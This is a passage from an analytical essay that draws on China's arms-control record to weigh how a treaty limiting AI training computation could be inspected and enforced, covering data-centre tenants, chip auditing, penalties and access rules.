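The suspect might be a foreign user rather than the state hosting the data centre, because companies rent computing power in other countries and use it remotely. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies doing this with advanced American chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule would make little sense unless Chinese firms were using foreign data centres or were likely to.

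If a Chinese company were renting the data centre in the invented case, inspectors would be looking at Chinese training records on foreign soil. The self-exemption view would then predict Chinese resistance, although no inspector had entered China, and the alignment view would predict it more firmly than before. The Yinhe is the nearest precedent, since China eventually allowed a search of Chinese property in a foreign port. But that took about three weeks, and the company could have finished its training run and moved the results to China long before then.

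If the tenant of a data centre in a third state were American, China might ask for the inspection and the United States might resist it, citing trade secrets or national security. The United States has already reserved a right to refuse chemical inspections at home on security grounds. The exemption in the November rule makes an American tenant more likely, since it leaves American companies freer to run large data centres abroad. Drafters of a rule for third states would therefore need to plan for American as well as Chinese obstruction.

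The operator may also start from a model that a Chinese company has published and train it further. The additional computation might stay below the limit even though the total is far above it. If the agreement counts the total, inspectors will need records from the original developer in China. If it counts only the additional computation, anyone can avoid the limit by starting from somebody else's model. Nuclear inspectors face a weaker version of this problem with second-hand centrifuges.

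### Where the nuclear comparison fails

No AI treaty gives China the lighter duties it has under the NPT. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would put inspectors in American and Chinese data centres as well as everyone else's. It would rely on challenge inspections and national intelligence, which China resisted in the negotiations on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. China's conduct under treaties that bind it as tightly as other members is therefore a better guide to whether it would join than its votes on Iran. Under those treaties, it has accepted routine visits to declared plants but fought over access to other sites.

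The proposed duties are slightly less equal than they look, because the ban covers new training. Companies could presumably keep using many of the models they had already trained above the limit, most of which belong to American and Chinese firms. A country that had none would be permanently behind, much as the NPT denied nuclear-weapon-state status to countries that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967. China might like the arrangement for that reason, but would have trouble reconciling it with an equal right to develop AI.

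Inspectors can find traces of nuclear material by swabbing surfaces, but a training run leaves no comparable physical evidence. Operators can delete or falsify logs, so inspectors need to watch the chips while they are working, or to have already installed something that keeps reliable records. Belfield describes one method, proposed by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which would help where the chips serve banks and hospitals.

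The product of a training run is also easy to move. A model consists of numbers called weights, which for a very large model may take up about a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a phone. Unlike plutonium, weights can also be copied. A penalty imposed a month after the violation might deter the next country, but it could not recover the model. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer able to run them.

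Limits on AI computation also go out of date. The IAEA's estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb has been stable for decades, but Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues propose to slow this by restricting research, which would mean interviewing scientists in third states about their ideas. If members instead have to lower the limits repeatedly, each reduction will need a decision, and China will have another chance to bargain over it.

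AI should be easier to police than nuclear programs in one respect, because hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, whereas countries can mine their own uranium and build their own centrifuges. Inspectors could therefore begin with chip sales records, as inspectors in Iran began with ore and rotor tubes. Counting chips is a more promising way to apply the nuclear model than swabbing walls for traces, as nuclear inspectors do, though it will not help much with chips sold before counting began.

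### What a drafter could take from the record

Some choices look better than others in light of China's conduct. The lessons below are inferences, and several rest on one or two episodes.

The strongest lesson is to settle the rule for access before anyone is accused, and to give no state a veto over it. China accepted such a rule in the Iran deal, where five of eight members could order access to a site. It might do so again, because it could openly oppose an inspection of its partner while the other members ordered it. A council made up only of the United States and China would lose this advantage, since neither could be outvoted. The founders would need to add other members before the first dispute and set the threshold as a share of the states still taking part, because the Iran deal's fixed number became harder to reach when the United States left.

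Penalties should be automatic, so that they do not depend on China's later agreement. China voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea at first, but later used its veto in both cases. Snapback is the obvious model for an automatic penalty, but after the Europeans used it, China declared their notice invalid and treated the sanctions as expired. A new agreement should therefore say who decides whether a notice is valid, and by when. China could still ignore the ruling, but it would have to reject a procedure it had signed.

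Suppliers can refuse to sell, a penalty that needs no international vote. For American chips, this requires only Washington and its allies. For Chinese chips, the agreement could make monitoring a condition of every sale. China set a precedent in Pakistan, where it requires inspection of the reactors it supplies but tolerates uninspected plants nearby. The condition would not cover American chips in the same country, so the two exporters would need matching rules. Otherwise, the one with looser rules could win customers from the other.

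The chips themselves might enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them, which could eventually reduce the number of inspection visits. A chip that stopped working without a valid permit would also make the penalty immediate. But states would struggle to agree on who issues the permits. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had such backdoors. China would be very unlikely to accept an American-controlled off switch in its data centres, and a third state might feel the same about a Chinese one. An international agency could issue the permits, but it would be an attractive target for hackers and spies.

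An AI agreement should name every measure inspectors may use. China's 2008 draft on North Korea left out sampling and referred instead to "scientific verification procedures", and even that wording failed. For a data centre, the list might include reading chip logs, taking a cryptographic hash of the model weights, installing power meters and interviewing engineers. A phrase such as "appropriate technical means" would be easier to agree on, but it would postpone the dispute over what inspectors may do until they arrive.

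Monitoring must begin before there is any suspicion, because a forbidden AI run may last only hours. China has accepted continuous monitoring of Iran, a partner, and paid small sums towards it. But when Iran ended the most intrusive part of that monitoring in 2021, China did not ask it to reverse the decision. The agreement should therefore treat an unexplained loss of monitoring as a breach in itself, with an automatic consequence. It would need an exception for honest accidents, because data centres do lose power and connections, but even a few hours' grace might give a cheat enough time.

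Keeping inspection separate from other bargains would also help. China has tended to treat Iran's openness as one side of an exchange. An AI agreement might offer poorer countries computing power in return for inspections, as both proposals roughly suggest, and that is probably the only way to attract many of them. If the rich countries then failed to deliver, China could defend a host that refused inspectors. The agreement could require the host to keep admitting inspectors during a dispute over benefits, and give it some other remedy, such as compensation.

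The hardest choice is whether members should reserve a right to attack a data centre. Doing so may deter a few governments from cheating, but it will also give every host a reason to hide its chips and to suspect that inspectors are choosing targets. After June 2025 China used the strikes on Iran to justify opposition it had shown for years, and the argument persuaded some people because it was partly true. A promise not to attack any site where inspectors are working would weaken that excuse. Scher and colleagues might reply that no promise should protect a project that could kill everyone. They could still accept the promise for monitored sites, where the danger is lower, and keep attack as a last resort against a government that has expelled the inspectors.
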